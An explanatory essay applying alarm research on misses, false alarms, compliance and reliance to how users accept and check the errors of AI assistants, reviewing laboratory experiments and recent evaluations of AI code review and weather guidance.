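# Misses, False Alarms and the Errors of AI Assistants: How Each Kind of Error Changes What Users Accept and What They Check

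## Two kinds of error and two ways of depending on an aid

A warning aid monitors for some condition and alerts a person, who then decides what to do. Examples include smoke detectors and the systems that warn pilots of another aircraft on a collision course. An aid can fail to report a condition that is present, which is a miss, or report one that is absent, which is a false alarm. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied for decades how each error affects the people who use these aids. People who have heard too many false alarms may stop responding to alarms, while those who have experienced a miss may start checking everything by hand.

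Generative AI assistants, which answer questions, write code and summarise documents in ordinary language, make comparable errors. Their answers contain false statements and omit things the user needed. Research on alarms provides terms for distinguishing these errors and asking how each affects users. The terms were developed for much simpler machines, and a single warning light is enough to introduce them.

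### One alarm, four outcomes

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) analysed how people respond to warnings, using the example of a light that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor. The carburettor of a piston engine mixes fuel with air, which can cool the air enough for its moisture to freeze, even in warm weather. The ice then chokes the engine, so gradually that pilots often overlook it. In *Light Aircraft Piston Engine Carburetor Ice Detector/Warning Device Sensitivity/Effectiveness*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Cavage, Newcomb and Biehl (1982) counted 329 accidents and incidents involving carburettor icing in American records for 1976 to 1980. The usual remedy is to turn on carburettor heat, which sends warm air through the system.

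The signal here, meaning the thing the aid is supposed to detect, is ice in the carburettor. There is either ice or no ice, and the light is either on or off, so there are four possible outcomes. When there is ice, it is a hit if the light comes on and a miss if it stays off. When there is no ice, it is a false alarm if the light comes on and a correct silence if it stays off. The technical literature usually calls a correct silence a correct rejection.

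A miss can end with a stopped engine, whereas a false alarm usually just leads the pilot to apply carburettor heat needlessly. Cavage and colleagues warn, however, that heat can make the icing worse when the carburettor is already well below freezing. A hit can also look like a false alarm to the pilot. One detector in the FAA tests warned of ice so early that the testers thought some pilots would not believe it.

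### Sensitivity and threshold

How often each outcome occurs depends partly on the aid's sensitivity and its threshold, which signal detection theory treats separately. The aid takes readings that tend to be higher when the signal is present than when it is absent, but the two ranges overlap. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out the standard version of the theory, in which each range forms a bell curve and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the aid is useless. The threshold is the reading at which the aid sounds.

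If the designer lowers the threshold, the light now comes on for some weak readings caused by ice, so misses fall. It also comes on for some middling readings from a clear carburettor, so false alarms rise. Raising the threshold does the reverse. As long as the curves overlap, no setting eliminates both errors. Reducing both at once requires higher sensitivity, which takes a better sensor or a better analysis of its readings.

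One detector on the FAA's test bench had a knob that, in the terms of the theory, set the threshold, although Cavage and colleagues call it a sensitivity control. The detector shone a beam across the inside of the carburettor and lit a warning lamp when ice blocked the beam. The effect of the knob's setting depended on the supply voltage. When the testers ran the device at a lower voltage than the one at which they had adjusted the knob, the lamp stayed on all the time. At a much higher voltage it never came on, even with very heavy ice.

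A second detector measured air temperature but not moisture, without which ice cannot form. At low engine speeds, its needle could sit outside the caution band while ice was visibly growing on the throttle plate. A wider caution band would have caught that ice, but it would also have produced more warnings in dry air.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, built the same trade-off between misses and false alarms into an experiment with student pilots, whose cockpit display warned them of aircraft on a conflicting course. Each run with a simple on-off alert included 80 aircraft, 46 of them in conflict. At a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms, again 20 errors in total. Designers tend to prefer the lower threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016),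 in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, call this a fail-safe approach and say that most decision aids are prone to false alarms because designers try to minimize misses.

### How much an alarm or a silence tells the user

A pilot who sees the lamp lit wants to know how likely it is that there is ice. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are right. Neither sensitivity nor threshold gives it directly. When the lamp is dark, the corresponding measure is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are right.

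PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

Both depend on the base rate, which is how often the signal is present among all cases. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate (the share of signals that the aid catches) and *f* for the false alarm rate (the share of signal-free cases in which it sounds). Bayes' theorem then gives:

PPV = *hb* ÷ [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

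NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) ÷ [(1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*]

In diagnostic testing, *h* is confusingly called "sensitivity". It differs from d′ because lowering the threshold raises *h* but doesn't change d′.

Take 1,000 cases, 10 of which contain the signal, and an aid that catches 90% of signals and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. On average the outcomes are these:

| | Signal present | Signal absent | Total |
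|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Silence | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15%, and the NPV is 940.5 ÷ 941.5, or about 99.9%. Although the aid's error rates seem low, about 85% of its alarms are false, because there are 990 cases without the signal that could produce a false alarm and only 10 with the signal that could produce a hit. If 500 of the 1,000 cases contained the signal, the same aid's PPV would rise to about 95% and its NPV would fall to about 90%.

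*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the PPV formula to screening a population for rare targets. It places the danger point where the expected number of false flags becomes comparable to the number of true ones. Many systems in use are past that point. Wickens and Colcombe report that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

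The bell-curve model also shows how moving the threshold of the aid in the example would change its results. The aid's d′ works out at about 2.9, and the base rate is again 10 in 1,000.

| Threshold | Signals caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 1.7 | 75% | 99.5% |
| As in the example | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 99.9% |
| Low | 9.9 | 271 | 3.5% | 99.99% |

The PPV varies much more than the NPV, which hardly changes. Because signals are so rare here, the NPV is a poor guide to how many of them the aid misses. A broken lamp that never came on would miss every signal and still have an NPV of 99%, because 990 of the 1,000 cases would contain no signal.

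### Compliance and reliance

A person can depend on an aid both when it sounds an alarm and when it stays silent. Meyer raised this distinction as a possibility in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and made it central to the 2004 analysis. Compliance is acting on an alarm as if the signal were there, as when a pilot turns on the heat when the lamp lights up. Reliance is taking no precaution while the aid is silent, as when the pilot flies and navigates without checking the engine gauges while the lamp is dark.

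Reliance and compliance are both matters of degree, and the natural baseline for each is what the person would do without an aid. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) measure them from this baseline in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, so compliance is zero if an alarm leaves a user no more inclined to declare a signal than they would be without the aid.

Meyer's analysis was normative, meaning that it concerned how a user ought to respond. Wiczorek and colleagues state the result most clearly. Of the two values, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. This is because a user never faces an alarm and a silence from the same aid at the same moment. When the lamp is lit, the relevant probability is that of ice given a lit lamp, and the record of the dark lamp doesn't affect it. When the lamp is dark, the record of its alarms is likewise irrelevant.

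The 1,000 cases show that the two decisions can have very different thresholds. Suppose the lamp is the pilot's only evidence. After an alarm, the odds of ice are 9 to 49.5, so turning on the heat is worthwhile if untreated ice is more than 5.5 times as bad as needless heat. When there is no alarm, the odds are 1 to 940.5, so heat as a precaution is worthwhile only if untreated ice is more than about 940 times as bad. A pilot who considers untreated ice 100 times as bad should turn on the heat after every alarm, although 85% of alarms are false, and leave it off otherwise.

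Most users have some evidence of their own, such as a rough-running engine. Douer and Meyer give the rule for combining it with the aid's output. Let *p* be the probability of a signal and *V* the value to the user of each outcome. The user should act when the evidence is at least β times likelier with a signal than without one, where

β = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [(*V* of a correct silence − *V* of a false alarm) ÷ (*V* of a hit − *V* of a miss)]

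The outcomes here are those of the user's own decision. The probability *p* is the PPV after an alarm and 1 − NPV after a silence. The user therefore needs two thresholds, and each predictive value applies to only one of them.

In Douer and Meyer's laboratory version of factory inspection, 40% of items were defective, and the better of two aids had a PPV of 82% and an NPV of 91%. A correct decision earned one point, rejecting a sound item lost one, and passing a defective item lost two. With these figures, β is 1 for an inspector working alone, about 0.15 when the aid marks the item as defective, and about 6.7 when it marks the item as sound. The inspector should therefore reject a flagged item even if it looks fairly sound, but reject an unflagged one only on strong evidence of a defect.

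Independence here concerns what the user should weigh, and the two predictive values can still change together. Lowering the threshold raises the NPV and reduces the PPV, so Wickens and Colcombe expect reliance to rise as compliance falls. Misses can also reduce the PPV. If the aid in the example caught 5 signals instead of 9, with the same false alarms, its PPV would drop from 15% to 9%, and a rational user might comply a little less. A fair test of the argument must therefore hold one predictive value steady while varying the other. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, remark that Meyer implied, but did not quite state, that the two responses are independent. Experiments have only partly supported this idea.

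### Other meanings of the same words

Research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly than Meyer does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI help. In this literature, reliance means adopting the AI's advice, over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose a programmer uses an AI tool to look for bugs. Accepting its report of a bug that does not exist is over-reliance, and so is accepting its report that faulty code has no bugs. In Meyer's terms, the programmer complied with a false alarm in the first case and relied on a miss in the second. A single over-reliance score cannot show which of these a user is prone to.

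*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the accept-or-reject measure also fails to separate people who followed the advice from people who had already reached the same answer.

The other clash comes from work on automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. A commission error is following the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. Both are the user's mistakes. In one of Skitka's experiments, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. These misses led participants who had the aid to make an average of 2.44 omission errors each, while participants without one overlooked an average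 of 0.18 of the same six events.

| What happens | Alarm research | Research on AI advice | Automation-bias research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid sounds wrongly and the user acts | Compliance with a false alarm | Over-reliance | Commission error, if other information was available |
| The aid is wrongly silent and the user does nothing | Reliance on a miss | Over-reliance, if silence counts as advice | Omission error |
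| The aid sounds rightly and the user ignores it | Lack of compliance | Under-reliance | Neither error |

With AI assistants, "omission" can also mean leaving out something the user needed without indicating that it is missing. This is the machine's error, and a user who notices the gap has not made an omission error in Skitka's sense.

### Aids that answer in prose

A warning light can miss a hazard by staying off, but an assistant nearly always produces some text, so its misses are rarely silent. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, a small pilot study with one model and one rater, tested an assistant on 69 cases in which an official US weather alert was in force. Without access to the alerts, and with a neutral prompt, the assistant gave falsely reassuring guidance in 26 of them. These answers described calm conditions or no immediate threat, though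 none denied outright that an alert existed. Such answers were hard to classify, even for the person who had built the system. Using a yes-or-no label, Fadurudeen counted 6 of 66 answers (9.1%) from the full system, which did receive the alerts, as false reassurance. Under a later scheme with seven categories, none counted as false reassurance. All six answers had named the hazard and then either played it down or dealt with it correctly.

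## What experiments with alarm systems found

If users behaved as Meyer argued they should, false alarms would lower only their compliance, and misses only their reliance. Experiments have mostly confirmed this for misses. People who know that an aid misses things check more while it is silent, but they generally still act on its alarms. The results for false alarms are less consistent. In several experiments, false alarms made people slower to act on alarms and also less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. In others, they changed only the response to alarms. Researchers disagree about why the two errors differ in this way and which does more harm.

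### Two aids with opposite errors

The asymmetry is clearest in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which later researchers often built on. Earlier experiments with simulated drones had suggested the same asymmetry, but the evidence was weak because their aids typically made only two or three errors of the more common kind.

Dixon and colleagues gave 32 students two tasks to do at once. In the upper part of a screen, the students used a joystick to control a drifting ball. In the lower part, they watched a gauge and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. Students had to add a coarse scale to a fine one while the needle moved. After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds. In half of them, the gauge went out of range and stayed there until the student reported it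 or the trial ended.

Eight students worked without help. The other three groups of eight each had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure:

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The false-alarm-prone aid differed from the perfect one only in its PPV, and the miss-prone aid only in its NPV, so the design comes close to the fair test that Meyer's argument requires. The researchers also told students which kind of error to expect, so those with the false-alarm-prone aid had good reason to doubt its alarms but no reason to doubt its silences.

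The students' own performance on the gauge task came out as follows. Here d′ is the sensitivity of the student together with any aid.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

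Misses did not visibly reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid gave an alert, students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond, and they did worse at the gauge task than students with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues also recorded how often students' answers agreed with the aid:

| | True alarm | False alarm | Correct silence | Miss |
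|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Miss-prone aid | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

Students accepted 93% of the true alarms, so there was little sign of the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. They took longer to respond to them, probably because they were checking the gauge first. Students detected nearly all the real failures with every aid, but with the false-alarm-prone aid they wrongly reported a failure in about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with about 18% for the miss-prone aid and 7% for the perfect one. Most of the extra mistakes with the false-alarm-prone aid therefore came from believing false alarms.

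Students with the miss-prone aid found 95% of the failures it missed. They had at least 18 seconds to notice each one, with the needle out of range the whole time, so these failures were easier to catch than many real hazards would be.

The evidence on reliance comes mainly from the joystick task. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm, when a student who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the ball. Mean error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect aid was significant, even in trials where the aid stayed silent and nothing went wrong. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were apparently watching the gauge even though their aid never missed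 a failure.

For the other two groups, Dixon and colleagues report a mean error of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid. Yet they say the perfect aid may have helped, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

Students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm they would need to check. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone aid, so students using it knew that an alarm was almost certain within seconds. Dixon and colleagues considered this possibility but objected that preparation should have made decisions faster, and decisions were slower. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because students might have been slower still without the early look. If they were preparing for the next alarm, their worse tracking would be a result of low compliance and would not show that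 they distrusted silence. The agreement rates are consistent with this explanation, because students accepted correct silences about as often with the false-alarm-prone aid (92%) as with the perfect one (93%).

The groups were very small, and the miss-prone group shrank to seven after the researchers excluded a student with unusually poor tracking. With so few people, finding no effect of misses on compliance is weak evidence that none exists.

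### Where pilots looked

Eye tracking measures checking more directly than tracking error does. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) followed the gaze of 39 student pilots, in four groups, who flew a simulated drone, searched an image of the ground for camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures. Each pilot met ten failures. One diagnostic aid made three false alarms and missed one failure, while another made one false alarm and missed three failures.

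| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time spent on the ground image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Seconds until first look at the gauges (busy periods) | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| System failures detected (busy periods) | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Ground targets detected (quiet periods) | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

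The looking times come from quiet periods, when pilots were waiting for something to happen. In busy periods, they were already inspecting a target when a gauge failed. The delay in the third row starts at the failure for pilots without an aid and at the alert for pilots with one.

The delays before the first look fit Meyer's account of compliance well. Pilots with the miss-prone aid turned to the gauges about four seconds after an alert, as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, almost as long as those who had no alert. The researchers estimated that pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid then examined the gauges for another 7.5 seconds before responding.

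Where pilots looked while the alarm was silent is harder to interpret. With an aid that missed failures, pilots watched the gauges more and the ground image less than pilots with no aid, but their detection was no better. With an aid that gave false alarms, they watched the gauges about twice as much as with a perfect aid, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to a general distrust. But this aid had also missed one of ten failures, so some checking was warranted. False alarms hardly changed how long pilots looked at the ground image. Dixon and colleagues later cited this experiment as evidence that false alarms draw attention away from other tasks, which overstates the result for the search for targets.

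### Making silence as visible as an alarm

In both of these experiments, the aid gave no signal when it detected nothing, so a miss was easier to overlook than a false alarm. In Dixon and colleagues' design, one of the two predictive values was also perfect, which may have made it unusually obvious which messages were trustworthy. Wiczorek and colleagues removed both features.

In one experiment, 60 students had to decide whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. Two seconds before each grid appeared, the aid showed a red cue for a threat or a green cue for no threat, instead of staying silent when it detected no threat. Each grid stayed up for two seconds, and half the grids contained a 3. Students gained or lost 10 points for each answer and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

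Each student worked with one of four cueing systems. Two had a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%. The other two had an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%. Students also did some trials without cues as a baseline.

The share of green cues that were right (the NPV) made no significant difference to students' compliance with red cues, whether it was 75% or 95%. The share of red cues that were right (the PPV) did affect reliance on green cues. Students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but when only 75% were, they treated green cues as if they carried no information, even though green cues were equally trustworthy in both cases. In the team's later analysis of the same data, response times showed the same asymmetry, but students' ratings of their own confidence did not.

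Reliance on green cues vanished with the system that had a PPV of 75%, even though it was slightly better at catching threats than the system with a PPV of 95%. Given that half the grids contained a 3, the first system must have caught about 92% of the 3s and the second about 89%. The first system's false alarm rate was higher, at about 31% instead of 5%. These results do not fit the suggestion by Wiczorek and colleagues that users who see a green cue consider how likely the system is to detect a threat when one exists.

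The students would have scored better by obeying the cues and ignoring the pictures. The better systems alone had a d′ of 3.03, while students using them reached 2.05 in the first block of cued trials and 2.39 in the second. The weaker systems alone had a d′ of 1.93, while students using them reached about 1.5 to 1.6. The students generally trusted both kinds of cue too little, and a low PPV further reduced their trust in the green ones.

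The groups compared were again small, with 15 students in each. That is enough students to show that positive predictive value can influence reliance, but too few to show that negative predictive value never influences compliance.

### Experiments without the asymmetry

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) gave 88 participants a simulated flight task and a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. The false alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. These results fit Meyer's argument, and the sample was larger than in either of the experiments that found an asymmetry.

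*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation (Schuler, 2024), reports a more recent experiment with consistent results. Participants tracked a target while an aid helped them find threats in images. The experiment tested five combinations of PPV and NPV, with 25 people in each. As participants saw how the aid performed over successive trials, they adjusted their responses to alarms according to the PPV and, independently, their responses to silence according to the NPV.

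In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tried to replicate an earlier finding that people make less use of an aid prone to false alarms than of one prone to misses, even when both errors are equally visible. Participants screened simulated baggage, some alone and some with an aid. A points system encouraged them to be cautious, lenient or neutral about declaring a target. People with the miss-prone aid were faster to report targets that were present, but the study found no general difference between the two kinds of error in their effects on speed or accuracy.

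Schuler also pooled the results of 22 earlier studies in which people did an aided task alongside another task. For each additional percentage point of PPV, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 0.74 points. For each additional point of NPV, the share of silences that they accepted without checking rose by about 0.89 points. The two increases did not differ significantly, so on this evidence people respond about equally to the quality of alarms and of silences.

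However, the meta-analysis does not settle the dispute about asymmetry. Schuler related compliance to PPV and reliance to NPV, the two links everyone expects, but did not estimate the disputed link from PPV to reliance. Schuler also treated differences in workload, age and expectations as noise, although any of these could explain why some experiments found a crossover and others did not.

In these experiments, false alarms sometimes reduced reliance even when the aid never missed anything. There is less evidence that misses reduce compliance, but some exists. When participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with the help of an imperfect aid, both kinds of error lowered both compliance and reliance, though false alarms had a larger effect on compliance and misses had a larger effect on reliance, as Meyer's argument suggests.

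### Why would false alarms reduce reliance?

#### Two kinds of trust

In the simplest psychological version of Meyer's distinction, people's trust in alarms is separate from their trust in silences, and each kind of error reduces one of the two. This explains the results of Chancey and Handley and of Schuler's experiment, but not the crossover that Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues observed.

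Trust does not always seem to connect errors to behaviour. Chancey and Handley examined this with a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. They found that false alarms lowered compliance partly by lowering trust. Misses lowered reliance, in that people checked more, but the evidence favoured no role for a loss of trust. People may have noticed that checking was necessary. Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust, even though they responded to different errors.

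Trust indirectly linked false alarms to reliance for participants in a high-risk condition. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), which reports on a study of the same design and size, describes a chain in which people's judgement of how well the system performs affects what they think of how it works and what it is for. False alarms could affect reliance through such a chain, although in this study the overall effect was too weak to appear in behaviour.

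Other attempts to show that trust explains these effects have given mixed results. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, a study of 44 participants with a similar flight task, trust partly explained why people agreed more often with a more reliable system, but it did not explain any effect of error type. Wiczorek and Manzey varied only the reliability of alarms and found that people's responses followed how reliable they perceived the alarms to be, with no sign that trust mediated this relationship.

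#### One general trust

People may form a single impression of an aid and apply it to everything the aid does. Any error would then lower both compliance and reliance, as happened in the search of aerial photographs. Dixon and colleagues thought false alarms in particular might have this effect by convincing users that the aid is "simply error prone".

If users complied according to their general impression of an aid's quality, misses should have lowered compliance too. Students with Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid saw it fail in 32 of 80 trials, but still accepted every alarm. The digit experiment is a stronger test, because raising the NPV from 75% to 95% improved the aid's overall d′ by exactly as much as raising the PPV did. Users with only a general impression of quality should have complied more with the aid that had the higher NPV, but compliance did not rise significantly.

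Dixon and colleagues point out that an effect in one direction only cannot rule out a single process. If compliance is harder to shift than reliance, and false alarms damage trust more than misses do, then misses could reduce trust enough to lower reliance alone, while false alarms reduce it enough to lower both. To rule out a single process, an experiment would have to show that, at comparable error rates, misses lower reliance more than false alarms do but lower compliance less. The available studies did not have enough data to establish this.

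#### False alarms are easier to notice

A false alarm interrupts the user, who looks and finds nothing wrong, while a miss may come to light much later or never. If users notice more of an aid's false alarms than its misses, they will think less of the aid and might trust it less even when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues offered this as one explanation for their results, along with the number of interruptions.

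The digit experiment counts against the simple version, because a low PPV still eliminated reliance even though both cues were visible and students received feedback after every trial. Wiczorek and colleagues note that a subtler version is still possible, in which people pay closer attention to alarms than to all-clear messages even when both are equally easy to see.

The wording of an aid's messages may affect how much more damage false alarms do than misses. In one baggage-screening experiment, false alarms did more damage even though the aid delivered all its judgements as text and participants received feedback every time. The difference shrank when the aid gave a neutral message instead of an explicit wrong judgement, which suggests that people react to being told something false as well as to being interrupted. But Bartlett and McCarley found no general asymmetry in the same kind of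 task, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result.

#### Fear of causing a miss

The last explanation is that reliance is easily lost. Doing nothing about a real threat is usually worse than checking for one that doesn't exist, so people may need a great deal of reassurance before they do nothing. Any evidence that an aid is flawed could then be enough to make them check. On this view, false alarms reduce reliance only because they are one kind of evidence that the aid is flawed.

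An experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), which Schuler describes, is often cited in support. Reducing the PPV from 90% to 70% cut compliance by about a quarter. Reducing the NPV from 98% to 93% cut reliance by about the same amount, so reliance looks four times as sensitive per percentage point. But the two changes increased errors by similar factors. The share of wrong alarms rose threefold, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. People who responded to the relative increase in errors would have reacted about equally to both changes.

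Wiczorek and Meyer tested more directly whether fear of a miss drives checking. In their version of the digit task, 72 students saw each image for one second and could give up 2 points to see it again before answering. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Some students were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. If fear of a miss drives checking, the students told about cancer should check more, especially after a "no target" message.

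Students re-checked the aid's messages more when the task was described as looking for cancer, and the increase was greater for "no target" messages than for "target" ones. They re-checked "no target" messages more often even when both kinds of message were correct 80% of the time. In the cancer version, students whose aid was prone to false alarms often re-checked both kinds of message, which looks like the asymmetry again. They re-checked much less when the same aid was described as sorting tissue.

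Two results weaken the explanation that people re-check out of fear. First, students with the balanced aid also re-checked its "no target" messages more in the tissue task, where neither answer was supposed to be dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that looking for a 3 still felt like hunting for a target. People may also re-check without fear because finding a 3 settles the matter, while failing to find one within a second leaves room for doubt. Second, the claim that risk produces the asymmetry depends on a three-way interaction between risk, type of aid and type of message, and that interaction was not significant. The averages fit the prediction, but with 12 students in each group they could easily do so by chance.

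Wiczorek and Meyer think their results support the idea that reliance is fragile more than the idea that false alarms have some special effect, but they say the results don't settle the question. This seems right. Fear of a miss explains more of the findings than visibility does, because the crossover persisted when Wiczorek and colleagues made both cues visible. But it doesn't explain why the false alarms in Chancey and Handley's experiment had no effect on reliance.

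### Which error does more harm?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse than misses. Their results on the gauge task support this for the aids they tested, but it is doubtful as a general rule. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 80% of the trials where nothing was wrong, an extreme rate, and the problems that the miss-prone aid failed to flag stayed visible long enough for students to find nearly all of them.

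The effect of each kind of error also depended on the task. In the drone simulation, pilots in busy periods detected 42% of system failures with the false-alarm-prone aid and 58% with the miss-prone one. The pattern tended to reverse when they searched for ground targets, where they found 75% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 61% with the miss-prone one, although the differences between groups in this task were not statistically reliable. False alarms mainly harmed the task that the aid was meant to support, while misses took pilots' attention from their other work.

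In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, as Schuler summarises it, student pilots were more accurate and did better at their other task when the traffic alert made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. The predictive values may explain this. Lowering the alert's threshold reduced the PPV only from 78% to 72%, while the NPV rose from 71% to 82%, so pilots had slightly less reason to trust an alarm but considerably more reason to trust silence. Because the comparison was with a balanced alert, it does not show that a surplus of false alarms is better than an equal surplus of misses.

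Comparing false alarms with misses is also of little use unless we know whether users can check the alarms. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), whose participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants had no way to check, many of those whose alarms were seldom right ignored nearly all of them, which is the full cry-wolf effect. When they could look up whether an alarm was genuine, they ignored far fewer, even after the researchers made checking more laborious. But when the researchers made the other task more demanding, participants began to ignore alarms again. If people have no time to check, a run of false alarms can lead them to dismiss a real one.

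The only sign in Schuler's meta-analysis that the two errors differ is in how often people checked. For each percentage point that predictive value fell, checking rose by 0.90 percentage points after silences and 0.52 after alarms. The difference fell just short of significance, and the data came from only two or three studies. The same data suggest that people switch from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them without checking when about 70% of alarms are right. For silences, the switch comes at about 60%. These figures are rough averages for laboratory tasks and should not be treated as design targets.

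Averages can also hide what individuals do. When participants in the chemical plant experiments could not check the alarms, most came to either follow at least 90% of them or ignore at least 90%. Participants ignored nearly all alarms only when half or fewer were genuine. An average compliance of 50% could therefore describe a group in which everyone follows every other alarm, or one in which half the people follow every alarm and the rest follow none. The second group is more dangerous because half its members would ignore a real alarm.

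## Deciding what counts as a miss or a false alarm in an assistant's answer

In the alarm experiments, researchers fixed in advance which trials contained a failure, so nobody could dispute which alarms were false. An assistant's answer comes with no such key. An evaluator has to make four decisions, in this order:

1. what role the assistant is playing, such as finding bugs or summarising a document
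2. what the signal is in that role
3. how large a unit to judge, such as a whole answer, a single claim or a recommended action
4. what a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence would then look like.

Calling an error a "hallucination" does not settle whether it is a miss or a false alarm. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "intrinsic hallucination" for text that contradicts the material given to the model, but also for cases where the model leaves out crucial details of a document. A count of hallucinations in this sense would combine misses and false alarms.

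Evaluators who don't define the signal precisely can mistake hits for false alarms. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges that compare answers with their source passages. The judges' task was to flag any factual error, but the researchers' labels recorded only whether each answer repeated one particular false claim. Flagging an answer labelled as free of that claim therefore counted as a false alarm. Human reviewers examined 25 of these flagged answers and found that 22 contained some other error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear.

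### Detectors

The old categories of miss and false alarm fit best when the assistant's job, like an alarm's, is to detect problems. In code review, an AI tool reads a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, and comments on anything that looks wrong, so the signal is a defect. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such systems on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. A review counted as a hit if it identified the known defect and as a miss if it did not.

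Google's Gemini Code Assist identified 8.1% of the known defects, yet 78.0% of its comments were useful. Many of the useful comments were about something other than the known defect, and some may have reported real defects that nobody had labelled. A comment about something else is therefore not necessarily a false alarm, and the 78.0% is a PPV only if anything worth a comment counts as the signal. Every pull request contained a defect, so there were no cases in which making no comment would have been correct. A team that wants to know whether it can trust a review with no complaints would also have to test the tool on sound code.

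The distinction between threshold and sensitivity also applies here. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), pushing an agent to find more bugs produced more noise, as a lower threshold would. In the newer version, when models criticised and revised their own reviews, all four found a larger share of the defects and a larger share of their comments were useful, which looks more like a gain in sensitivity.

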